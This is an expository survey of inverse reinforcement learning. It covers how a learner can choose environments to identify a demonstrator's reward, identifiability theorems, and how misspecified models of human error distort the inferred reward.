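# Informativeness versus familiarity in designing environments for reward identification

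## Learning a reward from behaviour in chosen environments

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. The inferred goal is expressed as a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm is given the reward and has to find the behaviour that collects the most of it. The program that infers the reward is called the learner, and the person who supplies the behaviour is called the demonstrator. The demonstrator is often called an "expert" in papers, though some demonstrators are not experts.

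A learner could copy the actions instead of inferring a reward. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain the drawback with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has a few example routes from an experienced driver. A robot that copies the driver learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but not what to do at an intersection the driver never visited. If it instead infers that the driver prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that aren't in the examples.

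In the basic form of the problem, the learner takes whatever demonstrations it gets, but often it can also choose the setting in which the demonstrator acts. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this natural whenever changing the setting is easier than collecting a demonstration. A robotics lab can easily alter an object's mass, friction or starting position, and a driving simulator can alter the road conditions, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. So it helps to pick settings in which a few demonstrations reveal a lot about the reward.

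### A maze with three goals

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) introduces the idea with a small maze. Three squares are goals worth 1 each, and some others are lava, worth −1 each. The person knows which squares are which, but the learner does not. The learner may add, remove or shift walls, but cannot move the goals or the lava.

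Researchers describe a setting like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here the squares), a set of actions (the moves), a transition rule that fixes where each action leads from each state, a reward function, and a discount factor that shrinks a reward the further off it lies. In the maze the discount factor is 0.9, so each extra step to a goal reduces its value by a tenth. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The long-run value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

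"Environment" means the states, the actions and the transition rule, but not the reward. When the learner moves a wall, it changes where some steps lead without changing what the person wants.

In a simplified layout, three corridors lead off the starting square. Goal A lies four steps to the left, goal B nine steps to the right and goal C twelve steps straight ahead, and the walk ends at the first goal reached. Each goal has a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so at the start A is worth 0.66, B 0.39 and C 0.28. The person therefore goes left on every run. After a hundred runs the learner can infer that A is good but almost nothing about B and C. There might be no goal at B, or one with a reward of 1.6, since a person who plans well would give up the shorter walk only if B's reward were about 1.7 or more.

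If the learner puts a wall across the left-hand corridor, the person turns right and walks nine steps to B. This single run shows that B is a goal, which a hundred runs without the wall could not, because a person with no goal at B would have gone straight ahead to C. A second wall, across the right-hand corridor, reveals C in the same way. Detours can reveal lava. Suppose the direct way to B crosses a square that may be lava at the fifth step, and a way round it takes eleven steps. If the square is ordinary floor, the direct way is worth 0.39 and the detour 0.31, so the person walks over the square. If it is lava, the direct way is worth −0.20. A person who takes the detour therefore gives evidence that the square is lava without stepping on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote algorithms that choose the walls automatically, and there are theorems on which collections of environments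 are enough to determine a reward.

Identifying the reward completely is neither possible nor necessary. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, and Kleine Buening and colleagues add that there is no point in using demonstrations on squares that no good policy would visit in any environment of interest. The practical aim is a limited form of reward identification, in which the reward functions that fit the behaviour are narrowed down until the remaining ones agree on what to do in the environments that matter.

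Failure to get that far can do harm when someone uses the reward elsewhere. If two features of a task always occur together in the demonstrations, the learned reward may attach to the wrong one, a fault that *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls reward confusion. An agent trained on that reward will pursue the wrong feature when the two no longer occur together. This is one route to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them towards an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard illustration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on video-game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward in that experiment was correct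 and the agent itself learned the wrong goal, but a learner in IRL faces the same kind of ambiguity.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The person in the maze has so far made no mistakes. Real people do, and a learner that treated every step as the best possible one would have to abandon the true reward at the first wrong turn. The usual remedy is to assume a softmax demonstrator, also called Boltzmann-rational, who takes better actions more often but not always. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula in its common form:

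P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its long-run value. The denominator sums over all the actions a′ open to the person in state s, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The parameter β is the demonstrator's precision, also called inverse temperature or rationality. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best action. At the starting square of the maze, going left is worth 0.66. Stepping into either of the other corridors is worth 0.53, because the best plan after that is to turn round and walk back to A, which takes six steps in all. Ignoring the possibility of bumping into a wall, the person goes left 36 per cent of the time with β = 1, hardly more often than chance. The figure rises to 63 per cent with β = 10 and above 99 per cent with β =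 50. A wrong turn at this square doesn't help a learner find out about B. The value of stepping right comes from the way back to A, so it is the same whether or not there is a goal at B. The person has to stray two squares down the corridor before B affects the next step.

The precision β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The softmax is also not the only reasonable model of noisy choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions the random-utility models used in marketing research, which add a random disturbance to the value of each option and have the person choose the option with the highest result.

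Using a single β also assumes that the person is equally careful about everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, drop that assumption and give each feature of a task its own precision. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care a good deal but be unable to watch the tilt of the cup, the obstacles and the laptop all at once. The demonstrations look the same in both cases.

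*Limited or Biased* (2022), which models investors in financial markets, divides departures from the best decision into systematic bias and random errors, which have no preferred direction. A person who knows the maze perfectly but occasionally presses the wrong arrow key is making random errors, and a lower β describes these adequately.

Systematic errors are errors that a person repeats. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, even though route B is the best. A softmax model given the true reward still confidently predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones. A person who had watched the first four days would expect route A.

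Habit is only one source of such error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, list persistent false beliefs, poor planning and temptation. Someone may set off for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. Similarly, a person in the maze who has never heard of goal C will not look for it, however high β is. The learner's model is misspecified when it differs from the demonstrator's actual behaviour. A softmax model can be misspecified because the person errs systematically, or merely because the learner has assumed the wrong β.

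### Informativeness and familiarity

Changing the walls in the maze mattered because the competing reward hypotheses predicted the same path before the change and different paths after it. An environment's informativeness is how much the behaviour in it can be expected to separate the remaining reward hypotheses. Calculating it always requires a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward would behave.

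Bajgar and colleagues use expected information gain, the average amount by which one more observation should reduce uncertainty about the reward, according to the learner's model. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 50% chance of a goal at B, which is one bit of uncertainty. In the open maze, a precise demonstrator goes left in either case, so the expected gain is almost zero. With the left-hand corridor closed, the demonstrator should go right if B is a goal and straight ahead if it is not. If the model gives both predictions a probability of 100%, the expected gain from one run is the whole bit. If it gives a wrong turn a probability of 10%, the expected gain in the same maze drops to about 0.53 bits.

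Kleine Buening and colleagues instead look for the environment in which the policy that best hedges between the remaining hypotheses about the reward would lose most, on average, compared with a policy made with knowledge of the reward. Villin and colleagues calculate how strongly the best policy in an environment responds to small changes in the reward, and favour environments where it responds strongly to changes in the aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Both measures depend on a model of the demonstrator. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to form the beliefs about the reward from which they compute the loss, while Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator follows the best policy with a known amount of randomness.

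Familiarity is how much practice the demonstrator has had in environments like the current one. None of these measures has a term for it. If one person is seeing a maze for the first time and another for the fiftieth, a learner that assumes the same β for both will give the maze the same score for both.

Counting earlier runs in an identical layout is easy, but deciding which other layouts are similar enough to count is harder. Whether a maze with one wall moved is a new maze probably depends on how the person learned the old one. Someone who remembers its layout has to update only one corridor, while someone who memorised a sequence of turns may have to relearn the whole route. Familiarity also differs from ease. An unknown maze can be one straight corridor, and the person with the coffee cup may have crossed that table every morning for years and still find three things too many to watch.

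A driver can serve for the everyday cases. The learner wants to know whether she prefers fast roads or quiet ones.

On her way to work she can take a fast ring road or a slower street lined with trees, and she has driven both for years, so this environment is informative and familiar. The lane to her parents' village is also familiar, but it is uninformative because it is the only route and she would take it whatever she preferred. On holiday in a foreign city, she comes to a junction she has never seen before, where she can take a motorway or a quiet riverside road. This environment is unfamiliar but informative, because under a model that gives her the same precision in both places, her choice there would separate the two hypotheses as well as her choice on the way to work does. The next day she drives through a mountain tunnel she has never been in, which is unfamiliar and also uninformative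 because it has no turnings.

All four cases are easy to find, so the definitions don't force informativeness and familiarity to rise together, or one to rise as the other falls. How they are related in the environments a learner would actually pick is an empirical question. Suppose the learner picks the foreign junction, and the driver, busy with the gears and the road signs, takes the motorway because she saw its sign first. The learner's model doesn't allow for this, so the learner will conclude that she likes fast roads. The learner had calculated the gain by assuming that she would behave as the model predicts. A designer therefore needs to know how far a real driver can depart from the model before the error cancels the gain, and how to allow for that when choosing the environment.

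## Theory of identification: what a new environment can reveal

A cautious designer who avoids the foreign junction and watches the driver on her usual roads for longer would often fail to identify her reward, even with unlimited demonstrations and even if she never makes a mistake.

### What a single environment leaves open

Suppose a woman walks from home to the office, where she stays. She can take the main road all the way, or a river path to a bridge and then a park path to the office. The discount factor is 0.9. If she gets a reward of 1 from the main road, 0 from the river path and 2 from the park path, then at home the river route is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, against 1 for the main road. If she instead gets 1.8 from the river path and 0 from the park path, with the main road unchanged, the river route is still worth 1.8. Both reward functions predict the same choices, including the same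 rate of mistakes, so a learner cannot tell which path she enjoys, however many mornings it observes.

Researchers call the change from one of these rewards to the other potential shaping. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and alter the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows, where γ is the discount factor:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains the potential of a place on arriving and loses it on leaving. Over a whole route these extra terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting point, so the value of every action in s falls by the same amount and the choice does not change. A potential of 2 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere adds 1.8 to the reward for the river path and subtracts 2 from the reward for the park path, which turns the walker's first reward into her second.

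Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is attached to. If she values arriving at the bridge, the two versions agree in every environment with the same discount factor, so there is no need to tell them apart. The theorems below let the reward depend only on the state, or on the state and the action, so here it is attached to the river path itself. The ambiguity then matters once the city reroutes the river path straight to the office. A woman who enjoys the river still takes it, which is worth 1.8 to her, while one who was only after the park takes the main road, so observing her choice on one morning is enough to separate the two hypotheses.

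Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted how much a single environment leaves open. They assume a softmax demonstrator with a known precision β, and describe her as maximizing reward plus a bonus for varying her actions. This gives the softmax formula of the previous section, except that her long-run values take her own later randomness into account. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. Her policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state have to add up to one. The other n are free, one for each state. For any function V that a learner cares to write down, the reward

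R(s, a) = (1/β) · log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, with V(s) as the long-run value of state s. Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all s′.

Behaviour also gives no information about a place that the person cannot reach, or about the general level of reward in a place that she leaves for good. A bonus for setting out from home would not change the walker's behaviour, because she collects it whichever road she takes and never comes back. If the office led back to the front door, she would make the trip repeatedly, and the bonus would give her a reason to prefer the shorter round trip.

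The remaining ambiguity is in the reward's zero point and scale. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an optimal agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves in every environment like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call such differences representational and argue that a learner can ignore them, unlike experimental ambiguity, which further environments can remove. The scale does affect the behavior of a softmax demonstrator, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the learner can infer the scale from those mistakes only because it has assumed a value for β.

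### Environments built for the purpose

Amin and Singh then asked how fast a learner could remove the experimental ambiguity if it could build any environment. They assume that the person always acts optimally and that the learner sees her complete policy (what she would do in every state). Their procedure begins like a knockout tournament to find the best state. The learner pairs off the states and lets the person either stay forever in one or move to the other, which shows which she prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

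After that, the learner offers the person a gamble in every remaining state. She can stay there or move permanently, with probability α of going to the worst state and 1 − α of going to the best. The learner raises α if she accepts and lowers it if she declines, halving the uncertainty each time. The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from 0 to 1. For a hundred states and an error of 0.01, about twenty environments are needed.

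Twenty is very few, but the procedure is not a realistic way to question a person. Each gamble is closer than the last to the point where she is indifferent, so by the end a small slip or a passing mood would decide her answer. People also have no experience of a world where a step sends them to the best or worst place for ever with a probability of 0.37. Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to suppose that a learner can influence the environment at will. For a learner restricted to a given set of environments, they propose a greedy rule that picks the environment whose result, in the worst case, rules out the largest volume of the rewards still possible. They prove that this rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy.

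*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also assumes a person who makes no mistakes, but splits the reward into an unknown part that she brings to every task and a known part specific to the task, such as a payment for parking the car. When the learner sets the tasks, it can adjust the known payment in every state at once until her choice changes, and the number of demonstrations needed grows as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. The known payment also fixes the scale of the unknown part. When the learner doesn't control the tasks, the guarantee is weaker. The learner proposes a policy, the person corrects it if it is bad enough, and the number of corrections is at most of the order of d² · log(d/ε). The learner may end up acting well without identifying the whole reward, because it never faced the tasks that would have revealed the rest.

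### Two sufficiently different environments

Cao and colleagues proved that a softmax demonstrator's policies in just two environments determine the reward up to an added constant, if the environments differ enough in their transitions or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive version of this condition. The reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can change it into the same alternative reward. The environments differ enough when no pair of potentials can do this, except by adding a constant to the reward.

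*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned the condition into a test that a computer can run before anyone gives a demonstration. The test uses a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state, one per environment, filled in from the transition probabilities and discount factors. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix (its number of independent rows) is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The walker has three states, so the required rank is 5. Her network has only four moves (the main road, the river path, the park path and staying at the office), so the matrix has four rows and its rank cannot reach 5. The two versions of the river path do not determine the bonus for leaving home.

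The test is often easy to pass. Rolland and colleagues found that, on a grid of 100 squares, lowering the probability of slipping to a neighbouring square from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough, so the new environment need not be exotic. But the theorem assumes that the learner knows the person's exact probability for every action. Cao and colleagues warn that with estimated probabilities the result is only as stable as the underlying system of equations, which is unstable when the two environments barely differ.

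Suppose the walker's river path is diverted on one day in ten, and she finds out only after setting off. With β = 5, she takes the river path on 96 per cent of mornings if she likes the park and on 98 per cent if she likes the river. The learner would need two or three hundred mornings to reach odds of about 20 to 1. With the path permanently diverted, one morning gives odds of more than 50 to 1. So a designer can often identify a reward with slight variations on a familiar environment, but will need many more demonstrations.

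Some parts of a reward cannot be identified from any number of environments. Rolland and colleagues prove this for states that include something the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather. Liking sunny days doesn't influence a person's decisions, because nothing they do changes the weather. Since the full reward can't be identified in that case, they also give a weaker rank test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed environments leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new one. On a grid with changing wind, four environments with different wind patterns were enough to pass this test, although the reward remained ambiguous.

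Knowing the form of the reward also helps. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, but identification required 799. Once Rolland and colleagues told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment), the same two environments determined it exactly. They concede that people do not follow their idealized model. Their results extend to a wider family of noisy demonstrators, but they call it an open question whether any member of that family describes real behaviour better.

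### Curvature as a measure of information

A rank test gives only a yes or a no, but a designer with a limited budget needs to know which environment to use next. Villin and colleagues give the most developed answer. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ, and that the demonstrator follows a softmax policy with known precision. They measure information by the Hessian of the optimal value, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to θ. The first derivative is the amount of each feature the demonstrator collects, so the second measures how quickly those amounts change with the weights. If a small change to the weights in some direction would make the demonstrator behave quite differently, the curvature in that direction is large, and a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights along it. The curvature is zero if the change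 would not affect behavior at all, and then no number of demonstrations will help.

For a single choice between two options, the Hessian works out as

β · p · (1 − p) · x²

where p is the probability of choosing the first option and x is the difference between the options in the feature concerned. The factor x is the leverage of the choice, that is, how strongly a unit change in the unknown weight changes the value difference. Doubling it quadruples the information. The factor p · (1 − p) is largest when the person is undecided. At an exact tie it is 0.25, and at the 98 per cent with which the woman takes the river path it is about 0.018, a fourteenth as much.

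The directions in which an environment has some curvature form its identifiable subspace. This subspace excludes potential shaping and rewards in unreachable states. It doesn't depend on the true weights, so a learner can compute it in advance. The available environments cover a joint subspace, whose dimension Villin and colleagues write as d_U.

Their learner first goes through the available environments in turn as a warm-up, because the Hessian depends on the unknown weights and a poor first estimate could lead it to misjudge which environments are informative. It then adds up the information collected so far and, for each environment, finds the direction in which one more round would add the most in proportion to what is already there. Suppose past demonstrations have supplied 100 units of information about speed and 10 about tolls, and a new road would supply 20 and 5. The ratios are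 0.2 and 0.5, so the road's information gain is 0.5. Each round, the learner requests a demonstration in the environment with the largest gain.

The rule works because the same quantity limits the damage. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward in an environment is at most that environment's information gain times a factor common to all environments. Demonstrating where the gain is largest therefore brings down the worst case. After N trajectories the loss in any available environment is at most of the order of

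d* · d_U / N

up to logarithms, where d* is an effective dimension that allows for randomness in the environments. The error in the weights shrinks only with the square root of N, but the loss depends on the square of that error, so four times as many trajectories cut the bound to a quarter.

The number of available environments does not appear in the formula, but it affects the length of the warm-up, which can use up to half the budget under the theorem. If the learner kept cycling through all the environments, the analysis would give a bound with that number in place of d_U. With 1,000 mazes and 50 unknown weights, the two bounds differ by a factor of 20, though the actual losses may be closer.

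The bound gains a second term for environments outside the available set. If a new environment depends on a direction that no available one covers, the learner has only its starting assumption there, and the resulting bias does not shrink with N. For example, a driver's demonstrations on free roads may reveal nothing about her view of tolls. Only a wider choice of environments removes that bias. These results assume that the demonstrator follows the model. When she does not, Villin and colleagues add an error term proportional to her suboptimality.

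### Expected information gain

The other main criterion is the expected information gain of the previous section, which comes from Bayesian experimental design. It requires a probability for every reward hypothesis instead of a single estimate with a curvature around it. For a given environment it equals

H(behaviour) − average of H(behaviour | reward)

where H stands for entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability. The left-hand term measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will do. The right-hand term is the part of this uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew her reward, because it comes from her own randomness.

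Leaving out the right-hand term can make a rule for choosing demonstrations fail completely. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally useless, so a softmax demonstrator picks among them at random, and the entropy of her actions is as high as it can be. An earlier rule, which chose starting points by the entropy of the predicted actions, selected the jail repeatedly and yielded no information, because the expected information gain there is zero.

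*AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) also uses entropy to generate informative environments. Villin and colleagues describe its criterion as maximizing the entropy of behaviour. For a demonstrator who never errs, this is the same as maximizing expected information gain, because her behaviour has no randomness once the reward is known. For a noisy demonstrator, the two criteria can differ, as they do in the jail.

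The 2025 paper by Bajgar and colleagues also distinguishes learning the reward from learning which choices are good. If the learner already knows that the ring road is better for the driver than the tree-lined street, but not by how much, further demonstrations there would sharpen its estimate of the reward without changing any decision. Their criterion PAC-EIG therefore measures information about how much the learner loses by each choice its current policy makes. It is the better fit for a designer who only needs the remaining hypotheses to agree on what to do. Both criteria assume a known β. In practice, a learner estimates the criteria by drawing rewards from its current beliefs and simulating a softmax demonstrator for each, so the behaviour it averages over comes entirely from the model.

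### Whether informative environments are unusual ones

There are reasons to expect these criteria to lead a learner away from what the person knows, and the simplest is that features are correlated. Suppose that at 19 out of 20 junctions a driver meets, the faster road also has fewer stop signs. Her choices there show that she likes the combination, but the likelihood has no curvature in the direction of more weight on speed and correspondingly less on avoiding stops. Only a junction where the faster road has more stop signs can separate the two. She has met one such junction for every 19 of the ordinary kind, and the rule of Villin and colleagues will rate them highest until it has data from a few.

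Greater freedom in designing environments makes this worse, as with the gambles of Amin and Singh. Villin and colleagues report that their rule often chose mazes in which no goal could be reached. Their softmax demonstrator moves at random in such a maze, which reveals that all the ordinary squares have the same reward. A person would more likely search for a way out, or stop.

Expected information gain is highest where the hypotheses disagree and each makes a confident prediction, but that confidence may be misplaced. Suppose there is an even chance that the goal is at B, and the learner can choose between two mazes. In the first, of a kind the person knows, the model correctly predicts a wrong turn 10 per cent of the time, so a run is worth 0.53 bits. The second is unfamiliar and has higher stakes. The model predicts a wrong turn there 1 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of 0.92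 bits, so the learner picks it. If the person actually goes wrong 25 per cent of the time, a run is worth only 0.19 bits to a learner that uses the correct error rate. A learner that still assumes 1 per cent will be 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer after a single run in a quarter of cases. The rule tends to pass over environments where the model underestimates the person, because their predicted gain is too low, so the errors that remain in the selected environments tend to be overestimates of her.

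However, the choices a model predicts confidently are often easy for a real person too. If one rival hypothesis values a motorway far above the riverside road and the other values it far below, the choice between the roads is informative under any of these measures, and a driver who hates motorways can make it without knowing the city. Large differences in value make the model confident and the person reliable, whereas near-ties are hard even on roads she has driven for years. This helps most at the beginning, when the hypotheses are far apart. Later, the remaining hypotheses differ little, and the choices that separate them become close calls unless the designer can magnify the differences, for example by offering twenty kilometres of each road instead of one.

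The argument from correlation also has a gap. The criteria favor environments that are new to the learner, which need not be new to the person. A learner that has watched only the driver's commute will rate a weekend road through the hills as highly informative, even though she may have driven it a hundred times. The two kinds of novelty coincide when the learner's data are a representative sample of everything she does, but people seldom collect demonstrations that way. A designer can also limit the available environments to ones the driver knows. The rule then selects only familiar environments, but any bias in the directions that her experience does not cover will remain.

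## Theory of demonstrator error: how a wrong human model distorts the reward

The guarantees so far assume that the demonstrator behaves as the learner's model predicts. No real person does, and the mismatch is likely to be larger in an unfamiliar environment. How much it distorts the inferred reward depends on the kind of error, and some kinds don't distort it at all.

### Reward and irrationality fit the same behaviour

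Behaviour depends on what a person wants and on how they turn those wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this second part a planner, a function that takes in a reward and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner observes only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward.

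Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. If someone in the maze always walks left to goal A, they may want A, or they may hate it and walk left regardless.

A less artificial pair causes more trouble. One person wants the goals and always takes the best step towards them. The other has every reward reversed, liking lava and disliking goals, and always takes the worst step by their own standards. Both walk the same route in every maze. If the learner closes the left-hand corridor, both turn right to B. New walls, which worked so well for reducing uncertainty about B, therefore do not help here, and Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing more environments cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity.

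A preference for simple explanations doesn't settle which planner and reward explain a person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner flip it back leaves the predicted behavior unchanged and barely changes the program's length. The shortest programs describe implausible explanations. One combines a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, so that every mistake counts as something the person wanted. They argue informally that a sensible account must be longer, since it would have to record, for instance, that irrelevant numbers change what people will pay, by how much, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Their proofs about program length assume a reasonable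 choice of programming language.

A learner that rules nothing out can also do a lot of damage, because whatever policy it follows, some reward compatible with the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. It therefore needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people want or what counts as rational that it cannot get from observation. The softmax model with a positive precision is one such assumption, since it excludes the mirror-image person, who would have to choose the worst option most often.

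### Which errors the softmax model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the learner infers a wrong reward. Given unlimited data, the learner returns a reward under which its model reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. They check whether that reward has the same optimal policies as the true one.

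A learner that assumes softmax behaviour can still infer a reward with the right optimal policies when the person's errors don't follow a softmax. The person only has to take every action at least occasionally and, in each state, take the best actions more often than any others. A driver choosing among three roads could take the best one only 40 per cent of the time, as long as she takes each of the others sometimes but less often. Getting the whole ranking of policies right requires the behaviour to follow a softmax, although its precision may differ from the assumed one and may even depend on the reward. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors.

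The weak condition fails if a wrong action is the most common one in any situation. A walker who takes route A every day although B is better violates it, and so does a driver abroad who follows whichever sign she sees first. Careless errors spread over the alternatives don't violate it, however frequent they are, as long as the best action remains the most common. The kind of error that unfamiliarity causes therefore matters more than the amount.

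The result also holds only for the environment in which the person acted. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models guarantees the correct optimal policies after a change in the transitions or the discount factor, even if the model of the person is perfect. A second environment is supposed to remove this ambiguity, but it also requires the learner to know the transition rule that the person has in mind when planning.

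Suppose a visitor to an island can cross a bridge or walk to a ferry. The bridge is worth 1.1 to her, and the ferry is worth 2 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. The ferry runs nine days in ten, but she believes it runs only half the time, so she expects 1 from the ferry and takes the bridge. A learner that knows how often the ferry runs, and assumes she does too, will conclude that a ferry ride is worth less than 1.22 to her. More visits by people with the same false belief only strengthen the wrong conclusion. This error would not arise on her own island, where she would know how often the ferry runs.

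Skalse and Abate prove that a mismatch in either the transition rule or the discount factor removes the guarantee for nearly all behavioural models. A person who plans fewer steps ahead in an unfamiliar place behaves roughly as if she had a lower discount factor. Their test is strict, however, because it requires exactly the same best policies. They expect a slightly wrong transition rule to give a similar reward, but their method cannot measure how similar.

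### Bounds on the reward error

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan measure both the error in the human model and the error in the inferred reward. They describe the reward by a vector of parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable under its human model. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. The human model's error is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability of taking an action to the model's probability for that action.

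One negative result applies to any problem with continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any finite record of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by less than the tolerance in every state and under every reward, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

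The proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. The intervals are so narrow that the KL divergence hardly changes, but the learner's inference depends on the probability density at exactly those actions. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter near 1 means they like high numbers, and one near 0 means they like low numbers. The only recorded choice is 1, so the learner infers a parameter near 1. In fact, the person likes low numbers but greatly overvalues numbers very close to 1.

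Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the quirks would have to coincide with the record. They therefore add two assumptions. One is that a learner with the correct model would find a single best-fitting reward, θ*. The other is strong log-concavity. As the parameters vary, the logarithm of an action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c, for every state and action. This prevents an action from losing favour as a parameter rises and then regaining it. The expected error then satisfies

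E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL

where θ̂ is the reward inferred with the wrong model. The divergence here is an average over the states the person visits under the true reward, so errors elsewhere don't count. The idea behind the proof is that the true reward can fit the record only slightly worse than θ̂ does, by about the KL divergence on average. If the fit falls off steeply on either side of its peak, a reward that fits almost as well must lie close to the peak.

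The constant c measures informativeness. For a single softmax choice, the curvature is β² · p · (1 − p) · x², which is β times the Hessian that Villin and colleagues use. Moving to an environment with more leverage raises c, but moving to one that the person knows less well raises the KL divergence. If a new environment does both, the bound on the error falls only if c rises by a larger factor than the KL divergence.

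The bound is not a reliable source of precise numbers because it assumes log-concavity, which can fail in very simple environments. Hong and colleagues give an example on a nine-square grid where moving up is the best action for parameters from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between. A state where the reward doesn't affect behaviour, such as the jail square, also breaks the assumption as stated, although the proof needs only the record as a whole to have some curvature.

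The constants are loose as well. For a person who is wrong about the transition rule, they bound the KL divergence by

2 · k · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where k is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and Δ the largest total difference between the person's probabilities and the true ones. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 800 · Δ. If the person misjudges the chance of slipping by a single percentage point, Δ is 0.02 and the bound is 16. That is the divergence for a model that gives odds of one in nine million to something the person always does. They have a similar bound for short-sighted people, which is proportional to the error in the discount factor. Both establish that a smaller error in the person's beliefs has a smaller worst case, but neither could tell a designer how much error to expect.

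Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject squared distance as a measure of the difference between rewards because two rewards can be extremely close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite order. Suppose a driver with a precision of 2 takes the faster of two otherwise equal roads 52 per cent of the time. The learner infers a weight of 0.04 on speed. If the unfamiliar surroundings lower that share to 48 per cent, the learner infers −0.04. The squared distance between the two weights is only 0.0064, but the fastest road is best under the first reward and the slowest is best under the second.

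Their alternative measure removes differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, and then rescales both rewards to the same size. The resulting distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike, and it is at most 1. In the driver's case, a shift of four percentage points produces a distance of 1. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also criticise the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems violate, and the lack of any argument that log-concavity is typical.

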